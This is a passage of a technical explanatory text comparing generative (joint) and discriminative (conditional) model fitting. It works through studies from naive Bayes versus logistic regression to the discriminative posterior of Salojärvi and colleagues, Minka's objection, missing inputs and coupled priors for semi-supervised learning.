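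The slower rate matters less on average, because in large samples the first term is normally distributed with mean zero and so lowers the loss about as often as it raises it. Thiry and Guth (2024), in *Classification-Denoising Networks*, average over data sets and find that the expected estimation error is of order 1/n for both fits, even if the family is wrong. In the copied-input example with 100 observations, the excess loss of the joint fit averages about 0.127, with a standard deviation of about 0.07. The conditional fit averages about 0.005, and most of the difference is approximation error.

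If the family is correct, the approximation error is zero for both fits, and Liang and Jordan prove that the joint fit's estimation error is no higher than the conditional fit's in large samples. This is because the inputs contain information about θ that the conditional fit doesn't use. Their example has a binary x and a binary y, with one parameter for the combination x = 0, y = 1 and another for x = 1, y = 1. Raising the second parameter makes y = 1 more likely when x = 1 and also makes x = 1 more common, so the frequency of x = 1 is evidence about the parameter. When all four combinations are equally likely, the average estimation error is 3/(4n) for the joint fit and 1/n for the conditional fit, so the joint fit needs a quarter less data for the same accuracy.

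The gain from joint fitting can be larger. Suppose x₂ is an independent reading with accuracy 0.8 instead of a copy, so the family with parameter θ is correct. The average excess loss is then about 0.24/n for the joint fit and 0.50/n for the conditional fit. When the two inputs disagree, the forecast is 1/2 whatever θ is, so the conditional fit gets no information about θ from those cases. The joint fit does, because frequent disagreement is evidence that the inputs are unreliable.

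These rankings hold as the sample size goes to infinity, and Liang and Jordan warn against applying them directly to small samples. If misspecification moves the limit of the joint fit away from the best conditional predictor at all, the conditional fit will predict better with enough data. But if the family is only slightly wrong, Liang and Jordan expect the joint fit to predict better at moderate sample sizes.

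Suppose instead that x₂ copies x₁ in 10% of cases and is an independent reading in the rest. The joint fit still converges to 0.8, but its approximation error is now only 0.0023. According to the large-sample formulas, it predicts better on average until there are about 90 observations. If x₂ copies x₁ in only 1% of cases, the joint fit predicts better until there are about 10,000.

### How much a good joint model can gain

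In 1975, Bradley Efron measured the advantage of a correct joint model by comparing logistic regression with normal discriminant analysis. Normal discriminant analysis fits a joint model in which the inputs are normally distributed within each class, with different means but the same covariance matrix. According to Ng and Jordan, Efron found that logistic regression is a third to a half less efficient when the normal model is true. It then needs roughly one and a half to two times as much data for the same accuracy.

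Ng and Jordan thought this comparison was of limited use because it assumes a correct joint model and a large sample. Their own theorem allows the joint model to be wrong. It shows that the number of examples naive Bayes needs to approach its limiting error can grow with only the logarithm of the number of features, while the number logistic regression needs grows in proportion to the number of features in the worst case.

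The logarithm appears because naive Bayes estimates the frequency of each feature in each class separately, and the chance that one such estimate is off by more than a given amount falls exponentially with the number of examples. A few more examples therefore make up for many more features. By a standard bound, about 450 examples per class are enough to estimate the frequencies of 100 yes-or-no features all to within 0.1 with 95% probability, and about 680 are enough for 10,000 features.

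To guarantee an error rate near its limit, the theorem requires accurate frequencies and also few cases close to the boundary between the classes, where small errors in the frequencies can change the guess. The second condition holds, for instance, if a fixed share of the features is informative and the features are independent within each class. Liang and Jordan add that the proof depends on naive Bayes splitting into separate small problems, which other joint models do not do. The theorem also covers only the share of wrong guesses, not log loss. In the copied-input example, naive Bayes has the lowest possible error rate but gives badly overconfident probabilities.

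Ng and Jordan tested the theory on 15 data sets. On most of them, naive Bayes started ahead and logistic regression caught up or overtook it as the training set grew, as predicted. Xue and Titterington (2008), in *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"*, point out that logistic regression did not show the expected advantage on six of the 15, mainly because the training sets were too small. They repeated the experiments and found the predicted pattern in all eight data sets with continuous inputs when the joint model treated the inputs as independent within each class, and in six of the eight when it allowed correlations. The joint model with correlations did better than logistic regression with little data and about equally well with more, which suggests that much of the joint fit's usual disadvantage came from the independence assumption.

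Xue and Titterington conclude that sample size alone is not a reliable guide to choosing between generative and discriminative classifiers. The choice depends on whether the analyst trusts the model of x and y together more than the model of y given x. However, *Discriminative classification with generative features* (2025) still cites Ng and Jordan for the expectation that naive Bayes outperforms logistic regression only in small samples.

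### Experiments on language

Naive Bayes and logistic regression differ in several ways, so a cleaner test is to fit the same model by both criteria. Liang and Jordan did this for part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word of a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. Their model, trained on 38,000 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, had about two million features and used only the word itself and the neighbouring tags. On new sentences, the joint fit tagged 93.5% of words correctly, with a log loss of 4.95, and the conditional fit tagged 95.6% correctly, with a log loss of 3.12.

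They then generated artificial sentences from the fitted joint model, so that the model was correct for this data. This time the joint fit did better, with 89.8% accuracy against 87.9% and a log loss of 7.30 against 12.43. Both results agree with the theory. But the artificial training set had only 1,000 sentences, so the two experiments differed in sample size as well as in whether the model was correct. The small sample probably accounts for part of the large gap in log loss.

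Klein and Manning, in *Conditional Structure versus Conditional Estimation in NLP Models*, studied word-sense disambiguation, the task of deciding, for example, whether "line" means a queue or a telephone line. They fitted a naive Bayes model of the sense and the surrounding words to data for 24 ambiguous words. They fitted it conditionally in two ways. The first required the word probabilities to sum to one within each sense, as they must in a joint model. The second dropped this requirement, which turns the model into ordinary logistic regression.

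| Fit | Test accuracy | Log probability of the senses given the words | Log probability of senses and words together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 73.6% | −55,252 | −1,816,757 |
| Conditional, proper probabilities | 72.3% | −19,854 | −1,954,977 |
| Conditional, unrestricted | 76.2% | −20,499 | −1,964,499 |

In the first row, only about 3% of the joint log loss comes from the senses, with the rest coming from the words. Both conditional fits reduced the log loss for the senses by more than 60%, while the joint log loss rose by about 8%.

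Accuracy fell slightly when Klein and Manning changed only the objective (their middle row). It rose above the joint fit's accuracy only when they also dropped the restriction on the probabilities, which enlarged the conditional family. Penn's slides wrongly attribute the improvement from about 74% to 76% to the change of objective alone. The experiment is good evidence that conditional fitting improves log loss, but weaker evidence that it improves accuracy.

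The unrestricted conditional fit was more accurate than the joint fit for 15 of the 24 words. The joint fit was more accurate for seven, six of which were among the eight words with the least training data. Klein and Manning note that the training and test data differed more than usual, which generally favoured the conditional fit.

One of their examples shows how a conditional fit handles overlapping evidence. In the data for "line", the words "transatlantic" and "flowers" each occurred once, both times with the telephone sense. After smoothing, each word multiplied the odds on that sense by 2 in the joint fit. In the conditional fit, "transatlantic" multiplied the odds by 3.74 and "flowers" by only 2.05, because the sentence with "flowers" also contained "phones", which already explained the sense. The sentence with "transatlantic" had no such clue.

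Conditional fitting does not always do better in language tasks. In *Joint and conditional estimation of tagging and parsing models*, Johnson reports that jointly estimated models did better than conditionally estimated ones. Klein and Manning attribute much of this to differences in model structure. The conditional model that did worse also made different independence assumptions. When Johnson fitted the same grammar both ways, the conditional fit was slightly better. In Klein and Manning's tagging experiment with a fixed model, conditional fitting raised accuracy only from 91.23% to 91.44%.

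### Comparisons with neural networks

Thiry and Guth argue that large neural networks may have strengthened the case for joint models. Simple models have large approximation errors, which favours the conditional fit. A large neural network can describe complicated inputs such as images much more accurately, so estimation error may matter more, which can favour the joint fit. They caution that their formulas hold only in large samples and that the terms they neglect could grow exponentially with the dimension of the inputs.

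In *Generative or Discriminative?* (2025), Kasa, Gupta and colleagues tested several kinds of transformer, the standard neural network for text, on nine classification data sets. They trained every network from scratch, using from 128 examples up to the full data. The discriminative network predicted the label directly from the text. One of the joint networks learned the probability of a text given each label, then chose the label that made the text most probable.

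The results depended on the size of the network. With a single layer, only the discriminative network kept improving as the data grew. With six layers, a joint network was best on small samples, and the discriminative one overtook it on larger ones, as Ng and Jordan's theory predicts. With twelve layers, joint networks again did better on small samples. On large samples, the best network was one that learned to fill in hidden words, an approach that Kasa and colleagues class as only partly generative.

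Those rankings are based on how well the networks assign labels. Kasa and colleagues also checked calibration, meaning whether events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time. On a data set of film reviews with five grades of sentiment, the twelve-layer discriminative network was well calibrated at every sample size, while the network that filled in hidden words was well calibrated only with a lot of data. A joint network can therefore label a small data set better than a discriminative one and still give less well-calibrated probabilities.

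*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) reports the strongest recent results in favor of fitting the joint distribution. It uses five benchmarks whose test data differ from the training data. In one, the task is to tell whether a person in a photograph has blond hair, and the training data contain very few blond men. A conditional fit can do well on the training data by relying on the person's sex, a shortcut that fails for blond men. A joint model has to describe the whole image, so it cannot reduce its loss much by learning the shortcut alone.

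The joint networks did best on all five benchmarks when scored on the hardest group or on data from a new source, and on three of the five when the test data resembled the training data. On a benchmark of birds photographed against land or water, they classified 79.4% of the hardest group correctly, compared with 32.9% for the best discriminative method. But the joint and discriminative networks for images had different designs, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the fitting criterion.

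Li and colleagues compared the two criteria on online comments, using the same network design and size for both, so their test isolates the effect of the criterion. The conditional fit labelled 91.4% of ordinary test comments correctly, and the joint fit 79.8%. In the hardest group, the joint fit did better, labelling 61.4% correctly against 35.7% for the conditional fit. This reversal is compatible with the decomposition, because moderate errors at inputs that are rare in the training data add little to the conditional KL.

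Li and colleagues also compared logistic regression with normal discriminant analysis on an artificial problem. One feature determined the class almost perfectly, a second agreed with the class 90% of the time, and about a thousand others were noise. The joint model in discriminant analysis was wrong because the second feature took only two values. Even so, discriminant analysis almost ignored this feature after as few as 16 examples, while logistic regression gave it substantial weight until it was trained on thousands. When they made the first feature four times as variable, discriminant analysis became the worse of the two methods, both on ordinary test data and on the cases where the second feature was misleading.

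## The discriminative posterior and the case for it

Salojärvi and colleagues extend conditional fitting from single estimates to the whole posterior. Their discriminative posterior is

p_d(θ | D) ∝ p(θ) ∏ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)

and the joint posterior is

p_j(θ | D) ∝ p(θ) ∏ p(xᵢ, yᵢ | θ)

The joint and discriminative posteriors use the same family and prior. Because p(x, y | θ) equals p(y | x, θ) times p(x | θ), the joint posterior is the discriminative posterior multiplied by ∏ p(xᵢ | θ) and renormalised. The extra factor gives more weight to members of the family that describe the inputs well.

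In the example with the copied input, after 100 observations, the outcomes favour θ = 2/3 over θ = 0.8 by nearly 100,000 to 1, but the inputs favour 0.8 by about 600 million to 1. The joint posterior multiplies these two factors, so it favours 0.8 by about 6,200 to 1. The discriminative posterior uses only the factor for the outcomes. With a flat prior, it gives y = 1 a probability of 0.798 when both inputs are 1, close to the true 0.8, while the joint posterior gives 0.938. After five observations, the discriminative posterior gives 0.767 and the joint posterior gives 0.882.

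Salojärvi and colleagues know of only one earlier proposal of this kind, a "supervised posterior" that Peter Grünwald and others presented at a conference in 2002 with a heuristic justification.

Bayesian regression uses the same product of conditional probabilities, but it starts from a conditional family and a prior on that family's parameters. The two methods sometimes coincide. The blood-test model with normally distributed levels has four parameters (two means, a common variance and the share of patients who are sick), but the risk given x depends on them only through the two coefficients in a + bx. The discriminative posterior for a and b is therefore the posterior from Bayesian logistic regression, with the prior on a and b implied by the prior on the four parameters.

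In other cases the joint family is more restrictive. With two yes-or-no inputs, logistic regression has an intercept and a separate weight for each input, while the family in the copied-input example has one parameter, which gives both inputs the same weight. Such a restriction helps when data are scarce, if it is roughly right. A joint family also provides a distribution for missing inputs.

### The older justification of regression

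Regression normally ignores the distribution of the inputs. Salojärvi and colleagues mention two situations in which Bayesians could already justify this. In the first, an experimenter chose the inputs, so they are not random. In the second, the inputs are random but have their own parameters. Heckerman and Meek (2013), in *Models and Selection Criteria for Regression and Classification*, a paper they wrote in the 1990s, set out the second case. Let φ govern the inputs and β govern the outcomes given the inputs, with independent priors:

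p(x, y | φ, β) = p(x | φ) p(y | x, β) and p(φ, β) = p(φ) p(β)

The posterior is then proportional to

[p(φ) ∏ p(xᵢ | φ)] × [p(β) ∏ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, β)]

The first bracket does not contain β, so it has no effect on the posterior for β, and the analyst can leave out the model of the inputs. This requires φ and β to have independent priors as well as being separate parameters. If the analyst believed that large values of φ tended to go with large values of β, the inputs would be evidence about β through φ. Analysts still routinely adopt both conditions. *Untangling Sample and Population Level Estimands in Bayesian Causal Computation* (2025) adopts them for most of its analysis and calls them "separability conditions".

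Many joint families do not meet these conditions. In the family with two inputs of accuracy θ, the inputs agree with probability θ² + (1 − θ)². If they agree 68% of the time and the family is correct, θ must be 0.8 or 0.2, and an analyst can work this out without seeing any outcomes.

Heckerman and Meek show that naive Bayes models typically have this property. With two classes and three yes-or-no inputs, a naive Bayes model has seven free parameters, and the distribution of the inputs also has seven free probabilities. For almost every value of the parameters, no other value nearby gives the same distribution of inputs. Enough inputs without outcomes would therefore nearly determine the parameters, including those that matter for predicting y. Heckerman and Meek therefore argue that combining a prior on all the parameters with the conditional likelihood alone can miss relationships that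 are important for learning, and they reject the practice.

The discriminative posterior does exactly this, so it needs a different justification.

### The six axioms

Salojärvi and colleagues derive the discriminative posterior from six axioms, which resemble those that the physicist Richard Cox used in 1946 to derive the rules of probability. In plain words, they are:

1. The posterior gives each member of the family a non-negative number, and these numbers integrate to 1.
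2. A function h gives a real number to each combination of an observation and a member θ.
3. A new observation changes the posterior at θ by a fixed smooth rule F, which depends only on h and on the previous posterior at θ.
4. The order of the observations makes no difference.
5. After a very large sample, one member has a lower posterior than another exactly when its conditional KL is larger, whatever the true distribution is.
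6. If every observation has the same x, the result is the ordinary posterior for the family p(y | x, θ).

The third axiom can't be taken quite literally. Bayes' rule divides by a constant that depends on the whole family, so the new posterior at θ depends on more than h and the old posterior at θ. The proof avoids this by working up to a constant of proportionality, which amounts to applying F to unnormalised weights and normalising afterwards.

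### From the axioms to the formula

The first part of the proof shows that updating must be a form of multiplication. Let w be the current weight of θ, and let h₁ and h₂ be the numbers for two new observations. Because their order makes no difference,

F(h₂, F(h₁, w)) = F(h₁, F(h₂, w))

Salojärvi and colleagues differentiate this equation several times and separate the variables. They find that, for some increasing function f, an update multiplies f(w) by a factor h that depends only on the observation and θ.

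Falmagne (2012), in *On a bounded version of Hölder's Theorem*, proves a closely related result that assumes continuity, strict monotonicity and that certain equations have solutions, but does not require derivatives. In one of his examples, light passes through two absorbing substances, and each multiplies the intensity by a factor, so their order is irrelevant. Order is also irrelevant when combining perpendicular sides by Pythagoras's theorem, √(x² + y²), but there the squares of the lengths add. Order-independence therefore implies multiplication only after a suitable change of scale. Salojärvi and colleagues choose the original scale by convention, which is harmless here because the sixth axiom requires agreement with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the weights themselves.

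The second part finds the factor h. As with the ordinary posterior, the data outweigh the prior in a large sample, and the log weight of θ is close to n times the expectation of log h under the true distribution. A smaller conditional KL means a larger expectation of log p(y | x, θ). The fifth axiom therefore requires the expectations of log h and log p(y | x, θ) to rank any two members in the same order.

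This must hold for every true distribution, including one that always produces the same observation. The average is then over a single value, so the members must have the same order under h as under p(y | x, θ). Therefore log h is an increasing function of log p(y | x, θ).

Distributions that produce several different observations then narrow down which increasing functions are possible. Suppose two inputs are equally common and y is always 1. Member θ₁ gives this outcome a probability of 0.5 at both inputs, and θ₂ gives it 0.9 at one and 0.2 at the other. The average log loss is 0.69 for θ₁ and 0.86 for θ₂, so θ₁ must end up with the higher posterior. But if log h were equal to the probability itself, θ₂ would win, because its average probability is 0.55. The only functions that preserve the ranking for every possible mixture of observations are straight lines with a positive slope:

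log h = A log p(y | x, θ) + constant, so h ∝ p(y | x, θ)ᴬ with A > 0

The constant is the same for every θ, so normalising removes it. For this part, Salojärvi and colleagues assume that only finitely many observations are possible. They argue that dividing continuous data into narrow bins can approximate them as closely as desired.

The first five axioms therefore lead to

p_d(θ | D) ∝ p(θ) ∏ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)ᴬ

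for any positive A. The sixth sets A = 1, because any other power would disagree with the ordinary posterior when all the inputs are the same. Salojärvi and colleagues describe this step as a decision to follow the Bayesian convention.

### The power that the axioms leave open

A does not affect which member is best, but it determines how quickly the posterior concentrates on that member. Raising the likelihood to the power A = 1/2 gives 100 observations the weight of 50. In the first coin example, four tosses gave odds of 8 to 3 for a bias of 0.8 over 0.4. Setting A = 1/2 reduces those odds to about 1.6 to 1 and gives a forecast probability of heads of 0.65, while A = 2 raises them to about 7 to 1 and gives a forecast of 0.75. In large samples, the posterior's standard deviation is proportional to 1/√A.

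A = 1 gives the right width if the family is correct, but the argument for it is much weaker if the family is wrong, because the ordinary posterior used as the standard may itself have the wrong width. Without inputs, the discriminative posterior is the ordinary posterior, so the normal model with its variance fixed at 1 is a special case. In that model, the power that gives the posterior for the mean the right width is 1/4 when the data have variance 4, and 4 when they have variance 1/4. All these powers satisfy the first five axioms. Later methods treat the power as a learning rate and choose it from the data.

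### How much the axioms establish

The fifth axiom assumes that the goal is conditional prediction. Salojärvi and colleagues point out that if it ranked members by their joint KL instead, the same proof would give the factor p(x, y | θ)ᴬ and, with the corresponding convention, the joint posterior. The axioms therefore show which posterior suits an analyst who cares about conditional prediction, given that updating is smooth and independent of order, but not that an analyst ought to care about it.

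The same reasoning would work for other losses. For example, an analyst who ranked members by expected squared error would arrive at the factor exp(−A × squared error). The sixth axiom would then not help choose A, because there would be no ordinary likelihood for the factor to agree with.

Another limitation is that the fifth axiom compares members two at a time. This is enough for concentration in a finite family with a single best member, but in an infinite family there may be no sample size that is large enough for all pairs at once.

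The theorem of Salojärvi and colleagues includes the claim that the predictive distribution is consistent, meaning it achieves the best possible utility in large samples. For infinite families, consistency requires further conditions, like those of Kleijn and van der Vaart, and it fails for some families.

Ties are also a problem. Read literally, the fifth axiom requires two members with equal conditional KL to have equal posteriors after a large sample, but in the earlier fair-coin example, the two tied members usually had very unequal posteriors. The proof requires only that tied members have equal average log factors, which they do.

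The axioms also guarantee nothing about intervals, because they concern only the order of the members. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, fitted a linear regression to data on homelessness in 505 census tracts of Los Angeles and compared the usual standard errors with sandwich estimates. For the share of industrial property, the usual standard error was 0.32 and the sandwich estimate 0.59. For median income, the figures were 0.19 and 0.11. With a flat prior, the posterior standard deviations in such a regression are close to the usual standard errors. Matching the sandwich estimates would therefore take a power of about 0.3 for the first coefficient and about 3 for the second, so no single value of A can correct both.

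### Minka's objection

The computer scientist Tom Minka had already argued that there is no need for a second kind of posterior. Minka (2005), in *Discriminative models, not discriminative training*, holds that a probabilistic model has only one correct likelihood and therefore only one correct way to fit it. An analyst who switches from the joint likelihood to the conditional one has really switched to a different model, with a second set of parameters θ′:

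q(x, y | θ, θ′) = p(y | x, θ) p(x | θ′)

Both factors come from the original joint family, but the first uses θ and the second uses θ′. If θ and θ′ have independent priors, the ordinary posterior for this larger model splits into one part for θ and one for θ′, as in the older justification of regression. The part for θ, p(θ) ∏ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ), is the discriminative posterior.

The original model is the special case in which θ and θ′ are equal. Removing this constraint lets the model fit the data better but increases uncertainty about the parameters. In the copied-input example, θ = 2/3 gives the right prediction of y, and θ′ = 1 gives the right distribution of inputs, because two inputs that are never wrong always agree, as the copies do. No single value can do both, so the true distribution is in the larger family but not the original one.

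Minka's formulation also allows compromises between the joint and conditional fits. Bishop and Lasserre (2007), in *Generative or Discriminative? Getting the Best of Both Worlds*, use a prior that keeps θ′ near θ without making them equal. A very tight prior gives the joint fit, and a very loose one gives the conditional fit. They tested this on photographs of eight kinds of object, with 400 training images, 40 of them labelled. The most accurate classifier came from a prior between the two extremes. The unlabelled images helped to determine θ′, which influenced θ through the prior, whereas with independent priors they would have had no effect on θ.

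Hahn, Mukherjee and Carvalho (2010), in *Predictor-dependent shrinkage for linear regression via partial factor modeling*, arrive at a similar compromise for linear regression. They were concerned that a joint model with many inputs is fitted almost entirely to the inputs. For example, oil prices in the United States and Europe move closely together, so a model that summarises them by a single factor keeps their common movement but loses the difference between them, which may be what the analyst wants to predict. Hahn and colleagues therefore use the joint model only to centre the prior for the regression, so the data can move the regression away from what the joint model implies.

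The weak point of Minka's construction is the independent prior. Heckerman and Meek had described the same larger model and objected that it can leave out real knowledge. Someone who believes that one set of parameters governs both the inputs and the outcomes has no obvious reason to give each its own independent parameters. Stephen Fienberg, commenting on Bishop and Lasserre, raised a similar concern. He suggested that a real subjective prior might replace the artificial distribution for θ′, so that the likelihood could still describe the phenomenon itself.

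Salojärvi and colleagues reply to *Principled Hybrids of Generative and Discriminative Models*, in which Lasserre, Bishop and Minka later developed Minka's idea. They accept that the discriminative posterior is a special case of that paper's approach, but consider the approach principled only if the larger model contains the truth.

This condition can fail in two ways, only one of which affects prediction. Suppose two independent tests each have an accuracy of 0.8, but a study mostly recruits patients whose tests disagree, so the results agree in only 40% of cases. The larger model is then false, because it implies that the tests agree at least half the time, whatever the value of θ′. But θ = 0.8 still predicts y correctly, and because θ and θ′ are separate, the posterior for θ is the same as it would be with a perfect model of the inputs.

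If p(y | x, θ) is wrong for every θ, no model of the inputs can make the larger model correct, and the posterior probabilities are as hard to interpret as those of any false family. But because θ and θ′ are separate, the posterior for θ still concentrates around the best conditional predictor under the usual conditions, whether or not the larger model contains the truth. The reply therefore weakens the claim that Minka's posterior expresses literal degrees of belief, but not the case for using it to predict.

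### Discarding the information in the inputs

The two views give a Bayesian different reasons for ignoring the distribution of x. On Minka's view, ignoring it loses no information about θ, because under independent priors the inputs contain none. An analyst who does not believe this should use a prior that links θ and θ′. Salojärvi and colleagues hold that the inputs may well contain information about θ, but that using it could make the model describe the inputs better and predict y worse.

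The second reason lets the analyst keep the original joint family and its prior, but ignoring the inputs makes predictions worse when the family is correct. In the example with two independent readings of accuracy 0.8, the conditional fit had about twice the average excess loss of the joint fit. If the family contains the truth, the two posteriors give the same result only in the limit of large samples, though Salojärvi and colleagues omit this condition.

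Despite both reasons, the inputs still matter when p(y | x, θ) is wrong. Buja and colleagues point out that the best parameters of a wrong regression depend on where the inputs fall. Suppose y = x² exactly and we fit a straight line. If the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best line has a slope of 1, and if they are spread evenly between 1 and 2, the best slope is 3. Inputs without outcomes therefore help determine which line is best, even though the line and the distribution of the inputs share no parameters. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) extends this point to other kinds of regression and concludes that there is little justification for treating random inputs as fixed.

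The discriminative posterior depends on the distribution of inputs only through the sample. If an analyst fits the line to inputs between 0 and 1 and then predicts at inputs between 1 and 2, the predictions will use the wrong slope, no matter how much data the analyst had.

With A = 1 and independent priors, both views lead to the same posterior and the same forecasts. They differ on whether the analyst can use another power. Minka's argument does not support this, because probabilities raised to another power generally no longer sum to 1 over the outcomes and so do not form a likelihood. The axioms permit other powers if the analyst gives up the sixth axiom.

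The views also differ on the objectives some researchers have used to compromise between joint and conditional fitting, which give the log-likelihood of the inputs a weight between 0 and 1. Bishop and Lasserre object that such an objective does not come from a well-defined model. For Salojärvi and colleagues, it could express the utility of an analyst who cares somewhat about describing the inputs but more about predicting y.

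## How the discriminative posterior performs, and what to do with missing inputs

Salojärvi and colleagues tested the discriminative posterior on artificial data with two equally common classes and ten inputs. Two inputs carry information about the class. Each is normal with standard deviation 2, and its mean is 5 in one class and 9 in the other. The other eight are noise, with mean 9 and standard deviation 2 in both classes.

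The fitted family also makes each input normal within each class, but it ties the standard deviation to the mean:

σ = kμ + 2

k sets how wrong the family is. At k = 0 every standard deviation is 2, which is correct. At k = 2 a distribution with mean 5 must have a standard deviation of 12, so the joint fit compromises between the mean and the spread. With plenty of data, it gives an informative input a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 5 in one class, and a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 8 in the other. If both informative inputs equal 9, this fit gives the correct class a probability of about 0.68, but the true probability is 0.98.

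Salojärvi and colleagues computed both the joint and the discriminative posterior for this family and compared them with Bayesian logistic regression. The training sets had 32 to 1,024 points, and the test set had 10,000. They scored the forecasts by perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss. A forecaster who spreads probability evenly over four classes has a perplexity of 4, and a perfect forecaster has 1.

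The joint posterior predicted best when the family was approximately correct. When the family was wrong, the discriminative posterior did best on small training sets and about as well as logistic regression on larger ones. Results were similar in ten repetitions at k = 2, where the discriminative posterior did consistently better than the joint posterior and, on small training sets, clearly better than logistic regression.

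The real classes have equal standard deviations, so logistic regression contains the true conditional distribution, and with enough data no other method can beat it. Its weakness on small samples may be partly due to the priors. Salojärvi and colleagues gave it a flat prior, but gave the means in the joint family a normal prior centred on 7, halfway between the true class means.

### A test on news stories

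The same paper reports a test on real data, in which models sorted Reuters news stories into four categories. The models were trained on 100 stories and tested on 1,000, using only the counts of the 25 most informative words. In one joint family, every word in a story is drawn from a single distribution for its category. In the other, a version of latent Dirichlet allocation, each story mixes several topics, and the category influences the mixture. The table gives the perplexities on the test stories.

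| Joint family | Discriminative posterior | Joint posterior | Single best conditional fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word distribution per category | 2.56 | 3.98 | 4.84 |
| Mixture of topics | 2.36 | 3.92 | 3.14 |

Guessing would give 4, so the joint posterior was hardly better than guessing. It may still have chosen the right category most of the time, because a few overconfident mistakes can greatly worsen an average log loss. The model may have been overconfident because it counted related words twice, as with the copied input. The paper gives no error rates that would show how often it chose correctly.

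The last column shows that conditional fitting alone was not enough. For the simpler family, the single best conditional fit did worse than guessing, probably because it overfitted the 100 training stories. Averaging over the discriminative posterior reduced the perplexity from 4.84 to 2.56.

This is weak evidence for the size of the improvement, because it comes from one small sample of one text collection, with no error bars and no comparison to logistic regression. The sampler was also a simple one that proposed random steps through the parameter space, and the document results rest on only 100 saved draws, so poor sampling could explain some of the differences. The discriminative posterior is harder to sample because every step requires computing p(x | θ) for every observation by summing or integrating over the classes and any hidden variables. Salojärvi and colleagues acknowledge that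 practical use will need better samplers.

### Rows with missing inputs

Logistic regression needs every input to make a prediction, and it has no description of the inputs from which to work out a missing one. Analysts therefore drop incomplete rows or fill in the gaps with plausible values, which statisticians call imputation. A joint family makes this unnecessary. If x₂ is missing, the family still implies a prediction from x₁ alone:

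p(y | x₁, θ) = Σ p(y | x₁, x₂, θ) p(x₂ | x₁, θ), summed over x₂

The discriminative posterior can then use whatever inputs each row has:

p_d(θ | D) ∝ p(θ) × ∏ p(yᵢ | x₁ᵢ, x₂ᵢ, θ) × ∏ p(yᵢ | x₁ᵢ, θ)

The first product runs over the complete rows and the second over the rows without x₂. Salojärvi and colleagues derive this formula by treating "missing" as another value of x₂, with a fixed probability λ independent of the other variables, and then applying their theorem to the enlarged family. If λ and θ have independent priors, λ doesn't affect the posterior for θ, so the analyst doesn't need to know λ. The formula would need a model of when x₂ is missing if, for example, doctors ordered the second test mainly for patients who later turned out to be ill.

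They repeated their simulation with 50% of the training data missing at random. The discriminative posterior still did better than the joint posterior when the family was wrong. At k = 2, logistic regression did worse than even the joint posterior, which surprised them. But they had filled in its missing values from the same wrong family, whose spread at k = 2 is much too wide. They had also used only one filled-in data set for each run of the sampler. The result may therefore reflect the imputation more than the regression.

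The drawback of summing over x₂ is that it uses the factor p(x₂ | x₁, θ), which is part of the model of the inputs that the discriminative posterior was meant to ignore. In the copied-input example, the conditional fit gives θ = 2/3, which yields the correct probabilities for y when both inputs are present. Suppose x₂ is missing from half the rows. In those rows, the true probability that y = x₁ is still 0.8, but the family gives θ, or 2/3, because at this θ it assigns probability 5/9 to the missing x₂ agreeing with x₁, when in fact they always agree.

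The best fit is therefore 2/3 for the complete rows and 0.8 for the incomplete rows. Fitting both together gives a value in between, so the forecast for complete rows is no longer right.

| Rows without x₂ | Conditional fit, θ | Forecast when both inputs are 1 | Forecast when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Half | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
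| Truth | | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The fit in the second row still has the lowest average log loss in the family if half of future rows also lack x₂. If all future rows will be complete, an analyst with enough data should drop the incomplete rows before fitting. The analyst could also give the two kinds of row separate values of θ. These would converge to 2/3 and 0.8 and make both forecasts correct, but each would be estimated from less data.

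### Coupled priors

Missing outcomes pose a different problem. The discriminative posterior cannot learn from inputs without outcomes, which are often cheap and plentiful, while the joint posterior relies on them fully even when its model of the inputs is wrong. In between is the coupled prior of Lasserre and colleagues, which builds on Minka's separation of θ, for predicting outcomes, from θ′, for describing inputs. Bishop and Lasserre use the form

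p(θ, θ′) ∝ p(θ) p(θ′) (1/σ) exp(−‖θ − θ′‖² / 2σ²)

where σ sets how far apart the two may drift.

They illustrate it with two classes of points in a plane, each spread out more horizontally than vertically. The fitted family allows only circular clouds. Each class has 200 training points, but only two of them are labelled. The purely joint fit mainly describes the cloud of points as a whole, and its boundary is at right angles to the correct one. The purely conditional fit relies on the four labelled points and does not use the shape that the unlabelled points reveal. Intermediate values of σ classified new points best.

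The coupling matters mainly when labels are scarce. For any fixed σ, the labelled data eventually outweigh the prior as their number grows, and θ moves to the best conditional predictor. With few labels and many unlabelled inputs, θ′ is nearly fixed, and the coupling pulls θ towards θ′. This helps only if the parameter values that describe the inputs well also predict the outcomes well.

In the copied-input example they do not, because unlabelled rows push θ′ to 1. Suppose there are 20 labelled rows, y equals the inputs in 16 of them, and σ = 0.1. With otherwise flat priors, the most probable θ is about 0.76 instead of 2/3, which raises the forecast when both inputs are 1 from 0.80 to 0.91.

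In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Hybrid Generative/Discriminative Methods*, Druck, Pal and colleagues (2007) found that the coupled prior raised accuracy in six tests on real text and lowered it in six, compared with a conditional classifier that used only the labelled examples. The twelve tests covered six classification tasks, with between 5 and 25 labelled examples per class and up to 5,000 unlabelled ones. On messages about real and simulated aviation and motor racing, with ten labels per class, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 81.6%. On web pages from 38 industries, with five labels per class, it fell from 35.8% to 28.1%.

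Druck and colleagues also fitted a single set of parameters to a weighted sum of the log-likelihoods for outcomes and inputs. Bishop and Lasserre reject this kind of objective, but it improved on the conditional classifier in all twelve tests. In both cases, Druck and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best accuracy on the test data, so the figures show what the methods could achieve with ideal settings.

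The shape of the coupling also matters. Agarwal and Daumé (2010), in *Exponential Family Hybrid Semi-Supervised Learning*, replaced the normal distribution with a conjugate prior, whose mathematical form matches the model of the inputs. Accuracy with the same kind of model rose in all six of their tests, for example from 69.0% to 76.7% on film reviews with 25 labels per class. They compared the two priors only on three data sets where the normal version had done well. On the film reviews, accuracy had two peaks as the strength of the coupling varied, and using unlabelled data lowered accuracy when the strength was badly chosen.

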